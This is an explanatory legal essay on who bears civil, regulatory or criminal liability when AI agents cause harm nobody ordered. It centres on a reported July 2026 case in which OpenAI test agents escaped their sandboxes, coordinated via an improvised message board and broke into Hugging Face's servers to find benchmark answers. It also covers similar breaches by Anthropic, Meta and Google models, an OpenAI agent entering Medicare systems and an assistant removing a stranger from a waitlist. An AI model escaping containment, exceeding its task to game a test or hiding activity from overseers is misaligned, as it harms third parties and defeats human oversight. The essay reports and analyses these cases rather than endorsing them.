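# Civil, regulatory and criminal liability for harm done by AI agents when nobody intended it

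## What happens when an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Since nobody approves each step, an agent can harm a person or a company in a way that neither its maker nor its user asked for. Whoever is harmed may then sue for damages, a regulator may seek a fine or an order, and a prosecutor may bring charges. Their chances of success depend, to very different degrees, on what somebody knew or intended. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

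### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products because the company wanted to learn what its models could do. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and looked for the answers there. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers and broke in to get them. They gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the answer their task required, and many carried on because they wrongly expected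 the scoring program to check how they had obtained it.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at the time. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that examined the agents' behaviour, found that about 1,200 had used the improvised message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to a summary by Redwood's Greenblatt (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions between 9 and 13 July. The earliest were on another firm's machines, which the agents used as a base. According to California's later lawsuit against OpenAI, the break-in at Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

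The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names suggest they were connected to the test. Along the way, agents got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, an AI cloud platform, and they later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

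Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model powered the system, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on OpenAI's network on 19 July led to an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

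OpenAI has maintained ever since that nobody told the agents to do this. Its August account describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff said several times at a security conference that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, agreed that there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

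Nobody has seriously disputed this, but people at OpenAI had some cause to expect trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. In early July heavy agent activity caused an outage in the system that hosted the message board. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, although, by OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or what it meant. The company also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Lawyers arguing about any fault short of intention will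 spend most of their time on facts like these.

### The incidents that came to light afterwards

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models, acting on their own from start to finish, compromised an uninvolved third party's systems. It was the first to become public, but companies that went back through their records found others, some of which had happened earlier.

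Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations, first in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helps to run such tests. Claude was supposed to break into fictional companies, but it broke into real ones because its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access when the connection was live. In the most serious case, it reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data, and it continued after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. A newer model in another test stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of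 the report had noticed anything.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a third party's service during testing. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta, too, pointed to a misconfiguration at Irregular. Two days after the disclosure, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's containment and ask how it came to authorise weaker safeguards for the test. Google had similar cases. Willison (2026) reports that Google knew of them in July but did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Its justification was that its model had done no harm and had withdrawn each time it recognised a real company.

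Unlike the earlier cases, the Australian case began with a task that had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it sent an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it until the next day. OpenAI said that it had found no sign of access to patients' records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) names two state bodies that were also affected, the New South Wales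 crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. OpenAI conceded that it should have told the government in August.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how common such events are, because almost everything known about them comes from the companies themselves. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control over agents in testing and published 27.

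### Misuse, careless tasking and unrequested wrongs

Sometimes a person deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a wrong. Covino and colleagues contrast the Hugging Face intrusion with a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, made public in November 2025, in which Claude carried out most of the operations but people directed and oversaw them. Misuse of this kind poses practical problems for investigators but few new ones for lawyers, because the spies had the intention and used the agent as their instrument.

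In careless tasking, somebody gives an agent a lawful job but frames it badly or grants too much access, and harm results. Anthropic's incidents come closest to this. Its staff told Claude to break in somewhere, set no limits on where it could look, and did not check that the environment was sealed. Anthropic classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's aims.

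The third situation is an unrequested wrong, in which the agent does something that no fair reading of the task includes. The Medicare breach is the clearest example so far, because the agent was asked to research medical spending and broke into a server.

The line between carelessness and an unrequested wrong is blurred, as a small Australian case shows. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and booked him into classes months further ahead than the rules allowed. When he then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list. A notice about the case from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, describes the removal as something the user had not explicitly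 approved and the agent could not undo (ASD, 2026). It is hard to say whether the man was careless. Moving up a queue always puts someone else further back, but he probably imagined the assistant would do it by refreshing a web page.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a similar borderline case. OpenAI asked the agents to hack, but only inside a sealed environment, and they left it. Whether the company was careless in building and monitoring that environment is a separate question from whether anyone asked for the attack. A claimant could lose on one question or both.

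The laboratory incidents involve fewer parties than most later cases will. When OpenAI tests its own model, it is the developer that built the model, the deployer that put it to work and the user that set the task. In the gym case, these could be three different parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model as a possible fourth, and points out that freely downloadable models make responsibility even harder to divide.

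### Three ways the law can respond

The table compares the usual form of each response. Details vary between countries and between statutes.

| | Damages suit | Regulatory action | Criminal prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured person or company | A regulator or, in the US, often a state attorney general | A public prosecutor |
| What that party must prove | Harm, a causal link to the defendant and usually negligence; no fault where strict liability applies | Breach of a statutory duty, often without proof of anyone's state of mind | A forbidden act and, for most serious crimes, a guilty mind |
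| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not in the US, UK and Australia; EU practice varies | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Who receives the money | The claimant | Public funds, though some laws also provide for repayment to victims | Public funds, though courts can often order compensation for victims as well |
| What else the court or agency can order | An injunction to stop or undo something | Changes to a product or its withdrawal, audits, reports | Probation under supervision, limits on the business; prison for individuals |

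Under the "more likely than not" standard, a judge or jury who thinks the claimant's account 51% probable should find for the claimant. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English and Australian lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Australian courts also consider how serious an allegation is, so a serious accusation in a civil penalty case requires better evidence. Many courts in continental Europe instead require the judge to be convinced of the facts, even in an ordinary civil claim. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is a far more demanding standard everywhere, and English judges now explain it by telling juries that they must be sure.

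The difference between the civil and criminal standards of proof could matter a great deal when the evidence concerns an AI agent. The records may run to billions of words, and most of the people who can interpret them work for the defendant. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and these agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently made false claims, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Such a reconstruction might persuade a civil court that a company's precautions were probably inadequate, but a conviction based on it would be harder to justify because guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

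A damages suit also needs a victim who wants to sue, and Hugging Face did not want to. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry, and notes that outsiders would not know about any private settlement. Regulators and prosecutors do not need the victim's consent. But a fine paid into public funds does not compensate a company that has spent a month rebuilding its servers, unless the statute or the court adds an award for victims.

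Slabe's main argument for keeping criminal law is that damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong. A conviction publicly condemns the company, and it can support an order to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme. The contrast is a little overdrawn, because regulators can obtain many of the same orders without a conviction. But they cannot produce the condemnation, and whether the company deserves it depends on somebody's state of mind.

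### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers call the required state of mind *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and rank its forms by how blameworthy they are. Suppose a dog bites a neighbour outside its owner's flat. If the owner set the dog on the neighbour because she wanted him bitten, she acted with purpose. If she only wanted the dog out of the flat, but opened the door practically certain that it would bite the neighbour outside, she acted with knowledge. She was reckless if she knew the dog had bitten people, saw that it might do so again, and still took it out without a muzzle. She was negligent if the danger never occurred to her but would have occurred to any careful owner. Under strict liability, she must pay even if the dog had never growled at anyone and the lead broke through no fault of hers. California's dog-bite statute applies this rule to civil claims.

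Proving negligence, unlike recklessness, does not require showing that the owner noticed the risk. Negligence is enough for most damages suits but usually not for a crime. Where it is enough for a crime, prosecutors must usually show a gross departure from reasonable care rather than an ordinary lapse.

Terms vary somewhat between statutes. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains that most ordinary US criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted "knowingly", which means she was aware of the facts that made her conduct criminal, whether or not she knew it was illegal. Some regulatory offences require that she acted "willfully", which means she also knew her conduct was illegal. Courts can treat wilful blindness, where a person deliberately avoids finding out, as knowledge.

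*People v. Knoller* shows how much warnings can matter to criminal liability for unintended harm. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People repeatedly told her that the dogs were dangerous, there were about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbour. Nobody suggested that she wanted this, but a jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge, and the dispute over what she had to have known reached the California Supreme Court. The court held that the form of malice in question requires "no more, and no less" than awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life.

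The Hugging Face intrusion does not appear to involve intent or knowledge, because there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack or knew of it while it was going on. Recklessness is arguable. Some staff had seen agents break out of their confines weeks earlier, as Knoller had seen her dogs lunge. But seeing an agent reach the internet does not amount to foreseeing an attack on another company, and the staff who saw the signs may not have been the ones who let the tests continue. Negligence looks easier to establish. OpenAI had monitoring software but did not switch it on for these tests, and by the company's own estimate it would have caught the problem. A defendant would answer that nothing quite like this had happened before, so no settled standard of care existed in July 2026, but that answer gets weaker with each new disclosure. Under strict liability, fault would not matter,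 and the argument would be about what damage the agents had caused.

### Why nobody can sue or charge the agent

The agents left evidence that would help a prosecutor if the defendant were a human burglar. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Others refused to take part. Among the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did.

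An AI agent cannot be a defendant, because only a legal person can be a party to a case. A legal person is a human being or a body, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the Law Commission of England and Wales, the official adviser on law reform there, as saying that AI systems have no separate legal personality "and therefore can neither be sued or prosecuted". Slabe starts from the same premise in his proposal for American and British law. In Australia, the law firm Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent* concludes that an agent's actions in commerce must ultimately belong to some person. It cites the tribunal that held that a chatbot is not a separate legal entity and ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot misled a customer.

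Legislatures could give AI systems legal personality, as they did with companies. The Law Commission notes that different kinds of legal person can hold different rights and duties. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission expects pressure to consider this "perhaps radical" option if the technology advances fast enough, though in 2025 it was not clear to the Commission that any system was advanced enough to warrant it. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's concern that, as systems become more autonomous, there may be harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable".

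Legal personality for agents would not obviously help the victims. An agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless somebody had to fund or insure it. It is also unclear who the defendant would be, because 700 agents took part, most of them running on copies of the same model, and each ceased to exist when its test run ended. The closest thing to a prison sentence so far is OpenAI's own decision to deactivate the research model that drove the attack, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it, which OpenAI (2026) announced in July. Legal personality could also let a developer shift blame onto an agent that has no money.

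A company is an artificial person too, and it can't be imprisoned. But it has assets, and Slabe points out that a conviction affects the shareholders whose capital is at risk and the officers whose careers depend on the company's reputation.

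## Does existing criminal law reach the company behind the agent?

A prosecutor who cannot charge an agent can still charge the company that ran it. American and English courts convict companies of ordinary crimes, including those that require a guilty mind, by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's own. But when an agent breaks into a computer and no employee wanted it to, there may be no guilty mind to attribute to the company. On the facts now public, a hacking charge against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore probably fail in either country.

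### How American law convicts a company

Under the American rule of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is liable for what its employees do as part of their work and for its benefit. The rule began as one about compensation, but the Supreme Court applied it to crime in 1909, when the Court upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction for paying illegal rebates to a shipper. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* recounts that the Court allowed prosecutors to attribute to companies the "knowledge and purposes of their agents". "Agents" here has the older legal sense of people who act on another's behalf, such as employees.

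Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) write in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that prosecutors must currently prove beyond reasonable doubt that at least one employee satisfied every element of the offence, including the state of mind. Prosecutors must also prove, to the same standard, that the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

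A company can rarely avoid criminal liability by arguing that an employee acted outside the scope of the job or didn't act for the company's benefit. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, an organisation "is not relieved of its responsibility" because an employee's act was illegal or against its instructions, though jurors may consider how diligently it enforced them. Benefit is even easier to establish. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020) reports that in a federal case against Sun-Diamond Growers, a farming cooperative, the court accepted that some potential benefit was enough, even if the conduct also harmed the company. An employee of any rank, even a junior clerk, can make a corporation guilty.

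The requirement that an employee had a guilty state of mind is harder to meet. A 2025 article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that has an AI agent handle its billing, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts assigning false codes that inflate government payments. Health care fraud requires somebody to have acted "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital did. At worst, someone was negligent in failing to notice. Neither the staff nor the hospital is guilty of the fraud, because corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", as a federal appeals court put it in a 2009 case against Philip Morris.

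### Adding up what employees know

Large companies divide their work so finely that no single person may know enough to be guilty. Under the collective knowledge theory, a court adds together what all the employees know and attributes the total to the company. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount, and wilful failure to do so was a crime. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

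The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and cannot claim innocence on the ground that no one person had combined it.

But the prosecution also had to prove wilfulness. The judge told the jury it could find this if either an employee had wilfully failed to report or the bank as an organisation had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The appeals court found evidence for both. According to one witness, a head teller had once skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff who suspected he was a bookmaker had not asked whether they should report him.

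Nyquist and colleagues argue that the conviction rested on the head teller, which would make it an ordinary case of respondeat superior. But the jury acquitted her and another head teller of helping the bank break the law, which somewhat weakens that reading. Later courts have largely declined to extend the collective-knowledge theory. In a 1990 case against LBS Bank, a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has its employees' combined knowledge, but said that specific intent cannot be combined in the same way. In civil cases about false claims for government money, appeals courts refused in 2003 and 2010 to find a guilty mind by combining pieces of knowledge that employees held innocently.

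Prosecutors came closest to collective intent in their case against Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility accused of breaking pipeline safety rules. In 2015 the court let an indictment stand although the grand jury had been told it could consider the actions of all the company's employees together. At trial, however, the court told jurors that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. The older decisions that the 2015 ruling relied on also concerned businesses that had deliberately disregarded a specific regulatory duty, under statutes where indifference could count as wilfulness.

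The US Justice Department has also become less supportive of the theory. Matthew Galeotti, who then led its Criminal Division, said in June 2025 that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct. In December, he and the deputy attorney general said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge a person.

Even if a court fully accepted the theory of collective knowledge, it might help a prosecutor show that OpenAI was aware of a risk, but not that OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. Some staff had seen the agents' message board and seen agents reach the internet. Others had handled the alert of 27 June or rebuilt the system after the July outage. Together, this suggests that the company knew its agents could escape their confinement. But none of what these employees knew included an attack on another company,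 so combining it would not show that OpenAI knew of one. Courts are reluctant to let a company protect itself by keeping its teams apart so that nobody learns too much, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI did this.

### From the boardroom to the senior manager in England

Under English law's traditional identification doctrine, a company had a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to embody it did. Judges called such a person the company's "directing mind and will". The classic case is *Tesco v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packets and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was that of "another person". The Lords held that the manager was "another person" because he ran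 one of several hundred shops and did not embody the company.

The doctrine favoured big companies, whose directors are seldom involved in the work that goes wrong. Parliament relaxed it for economic crimes from 26 December 2023, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains. A company was then guilty of such a crime if one of its senior managers committed it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that the rule that has since replaced the 2023 one has the same condition about authority.

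That replacement is section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which covers all criminal offences. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists computer misuse among them. The section came into force on 29 June 2026 and, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, applies to offences committed on or after that date. The attack on Hugging Face began ten days later, on 9 July.

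The term "senior manager" is broad. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines it as anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that influence over decisions matters more than job title. It also says that a good compliance programme is not a defence for the company. The head of a team that tests models for hacking ability could well qualify as a senior manager.

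Section 250 enlarges the group of people whose crimes count as the company's, but a manager in that group still has to commit the offence. The same limit applies in the United States, where the group includes every employee.

### The Hugging Face facts under US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking, and it supports civil suits as well as prosecutions. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a prosecutor could prove several of the elements with little trouble. A "person" under the Act can be a corporation. A "protected computer" can be any computer used in interstate commerce, which clearly includes Hugging Face's servers. Nobody at Hugging Face had authorised the agents to enter, and they took private code.

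Damage is a little more open to argument. The Act defines it as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system" or information. The agents probably impaired the integrity of a system when they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They also copied files, but a defence lawyer could say that copying leaves files intact. The cost of responding to an attack counts as loss, and $5,000 of loss is enough to make reckless damage a felony. The maximum penalty for an individual is five years in prison, while a company would face a fine.

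The mental elements are where the case runs into trouble.

| Offence | Mental element in the statute | Difficulty on the Hugging Face facts |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" | No known person intended to enter Hugging Face |
| (a)(4): computer fraud | "knowingly and with intent to defraud" | No known person intended to defraud anybody |
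| (a)(5)(A): intentional damage | "knowingly causes the transmission" of code and "intentionally causes damage" | Staff started the agents, but nobody appears to have intended damage |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | "intentionally accesses" and "recklessly causes damage" | Recklessness is arguable, but intentional access is missing |
| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | "intentionally accesses", with no mental element for the damage and loss | Intentional access is missing |

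Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). There is no evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew during the attack that the agents were inside Hugging Face.

### Reckless damage still needs intentional access

Several lawyers have nevertheless looked to subsection (a)(5)(B), because it contains the word "recklessly". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI may have disregarded a known risk when it set a highly capable model to exploit software weaknesses, with its safeguards deliberately turned off and a restricted link to the outside world. They call this a plausible theory of criminal liability. Senator Josh Hawley used similar language, calling the decisions of OpenAI's leadership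 "reckless", according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

The theory may well describe how OpenAI ran the test, but recklessness is not enough for the access element of the offence, which requires intent. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in California and other western states, requires the jury to find first that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization", and only then to consider whether the defendant recklessly impaired data or a system. Similarly, a man who leaves his gate open, knowing that his dog wanders, may be reckless about the neighbour's flowerbeds, but he has not intentionally entered the neighbour's garden.

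A prosecutor's best answer would be that OpenAI did intend its agents to access computers, since the test was of hacking. But OpenAI meant them to access computers inside the sandbox, where it could authorise any access. To convict, a court would have to accept either that intending to enter one's own test machines counts as intending to enter someone else's servers, or that running a poorly isolated test counts as intentionally accessing systems outside it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

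They find some support in *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 civil case in Georgia over a remote software update that caused damage Porsche did not intend. The court found that the car's owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA, which helps to show that a company can be liable for damage it never wanted. But Porsche did intend the access, because it chose to send the update to customers' cars, whereas OpenAI did not choose to send its agents to Hugging Face.

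### What Robert Morris intended

The closest criminal precedent, almost as old as the CFAA, is the case of Robert Tappan Morris. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weak security on the early internet and meant the worm to spread widely but unnoticed. It spread by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using a feature that let trusted machines skip passwords, and guessing passwords. To keep copies from piling up, Morris had the worm check whether a machine already carried one. He worried that administrators would fake a "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time the answer was "yes".

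Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. After he released it on 2 November, it reinfected machines far faster than he expected, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

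Morris argued on appeal that he had never intended to stop anybody from using a computer. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that the prosecution did not have to prove that he had. As the statute then read, "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage, and Morris had intended the access because he designed the worm to enter computers on which he had no account.

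After *Morris*, an AI company therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that software carried out the break-in without further direction, or that the damage went beyond anything the software's author wanted. Morris did not pick each machine himself, so a general plan to enter other people's computers was enough. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's staff had no such plan. If an engineer had told the agents to get the answers from any server that held them, *Morris* would be a strong precedent for the prosecution.

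The court's account of the statute's history supports this difference. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in subsection (a)(2). According to a Senate report from that year, the law should cover intentional acts of unauthorised access but not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones. The most obvious accusation against OpenAI is carelessness. "Mistaken" fits Anthropic, whose staff told Claude to break into companies that they believed were fictional.

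### The same gap in the UK

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the intrusion involved such intent. The firm sees a possible gap in the Act, because it is unclear whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system is an offence.

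Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor. It covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. It also treats causing an act as doing it, which could cover a company that sets an agent running. But the defendant must know at the time that the act is unauthorised, and people who do not know that an agent is attacking a third party cannot know that the attack is unauthorised. A company that was merely reckless would therefore not be liable under either the British statute, which requires this knowledge, or the American one, which requires intent. Section 250 would not change the result unless a senior manager had the necessary knowledge.

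### If the agents had been employees

Lawyers who have followed the incident disagree about how much this matters. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He was unsure that an amendment would help, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology.

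Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out how odd that outcome is. At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, he suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession.

Ohm is right about how it would read with an employee in the agent's place. An employee who wrote that an attack was outside the intended scope, and then carried it out, would have put the intention in writing. Respondeat superior would then probably attribute the crime to OpenAI. The break-in grew out of assigned work, and a higher test score might count as the small benefit that courts require, even if a false score was worthless to the company. But the substitution adds a human being with a guilty mind, the one thing the prosecution lacks. Some scholars want courts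 to count an agent's acts as the company's own, and Ohm's exercise illustrates well why they do, but it doesn't show that present law allows it.

### Does repetition turn surprise into knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, another one is "at a minimum knowing". Mishcon de Reya argues more mildly that the next company will find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen the consequences.

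The milder version is easier to defend, because criminal lawyers distinguish between knowing that something can happen and knowing that it is happening. A haulage company with 5,000 lorries knows that some of them will crash this year, but it does not knowingly cause each crash. It may be reckless if it sends out a lorry with brakes that it knows are faulty, and it comes close to knowledge only when a crash is practically certain. Previous incidents similarly make it hard for an AI company to deny that it was aware of a risk, which is the main element of recklessness, but they do not show that anyone knew of a particular break-in.

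Kajunju would be right in one situation, where a company repeated OpenAI's test with the same kind of agents, the same unsolved tasks and the same hole in the sandbox. Hundreds of agents joined the attack during that test, so another break-in would be close to certain, and a jury could treat that near-certainty as knowledge. A jury would have less reason to find knowledge if the company had changed its model and repaired its sandbox, even if the repair failed.

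Prosecutors can also use the doctrine of wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a company that copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court said recklessness is not enough. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the doctrine could become important where a company deploys highly capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results.

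If someone at OpenAI left the monitoring software off to avoid finding out what the agents were doing, that would look like wilful blindness, but it was carelessness if nobody had got round to connecting it or if it seemed unnecessary in a sealed environment. The public record doesn't establish why the software was off, though nothing in it suggests that anyone wanted not to know.

The earlier warnings are similarly ambiguous. In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that somebody at OpenAI noticed the first message board in May, shut it down and did not raise the alarm. He thinks this reaction makes sense only if agents were trying such things all the time. If he is right, a prosecutor could argue that staff knew how agents behave, while the defence could argue that a long run of harmless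 escapes had led them to expect another harmless one. California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of missing warnings, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), but a missed warning is better evidence of negligence than of knowledge.

The defendant must also have had the knowledge when the offence took place. Anthropic, for example, discovered Claude's break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anyone at OpenAI could therefore have known of far fewer of the incidents Kajunju relies on at 9 July than by October.

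Even proof of knowledge might not be enough under the CFAA. Wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, but the offences that best fit the intrusion require intentional access. Congress chose "intentionally" because it thought "knowingly" was too broad. A prosecutor could argue that someone who starts an agent, practically certain that it will break in, intends the break-in, but no court has considered this argument for AI agents. Kajunju concedes that applying the Act could be complicated. His argument would be stronger under a statute that requires only knowledge, such as California's computer crime law, most of whose offences begin with "knowingly".

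### The executive order and the absence of charges

Five weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against people who use AI to enter or damage computers illegally. The directive expressly covers people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later use in a crime.

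This wording fits a criminal who uses an agent as a tool much better than a developer who has lost control of one. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to prioritize, but cannot change what they must prove. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that, with the order in place, companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal and civil exposure that "did not exist just a few months ago". Alston & Bird more accurately describes the order as a signal about enforcement that leaves the scope of the CFAA unchanged.

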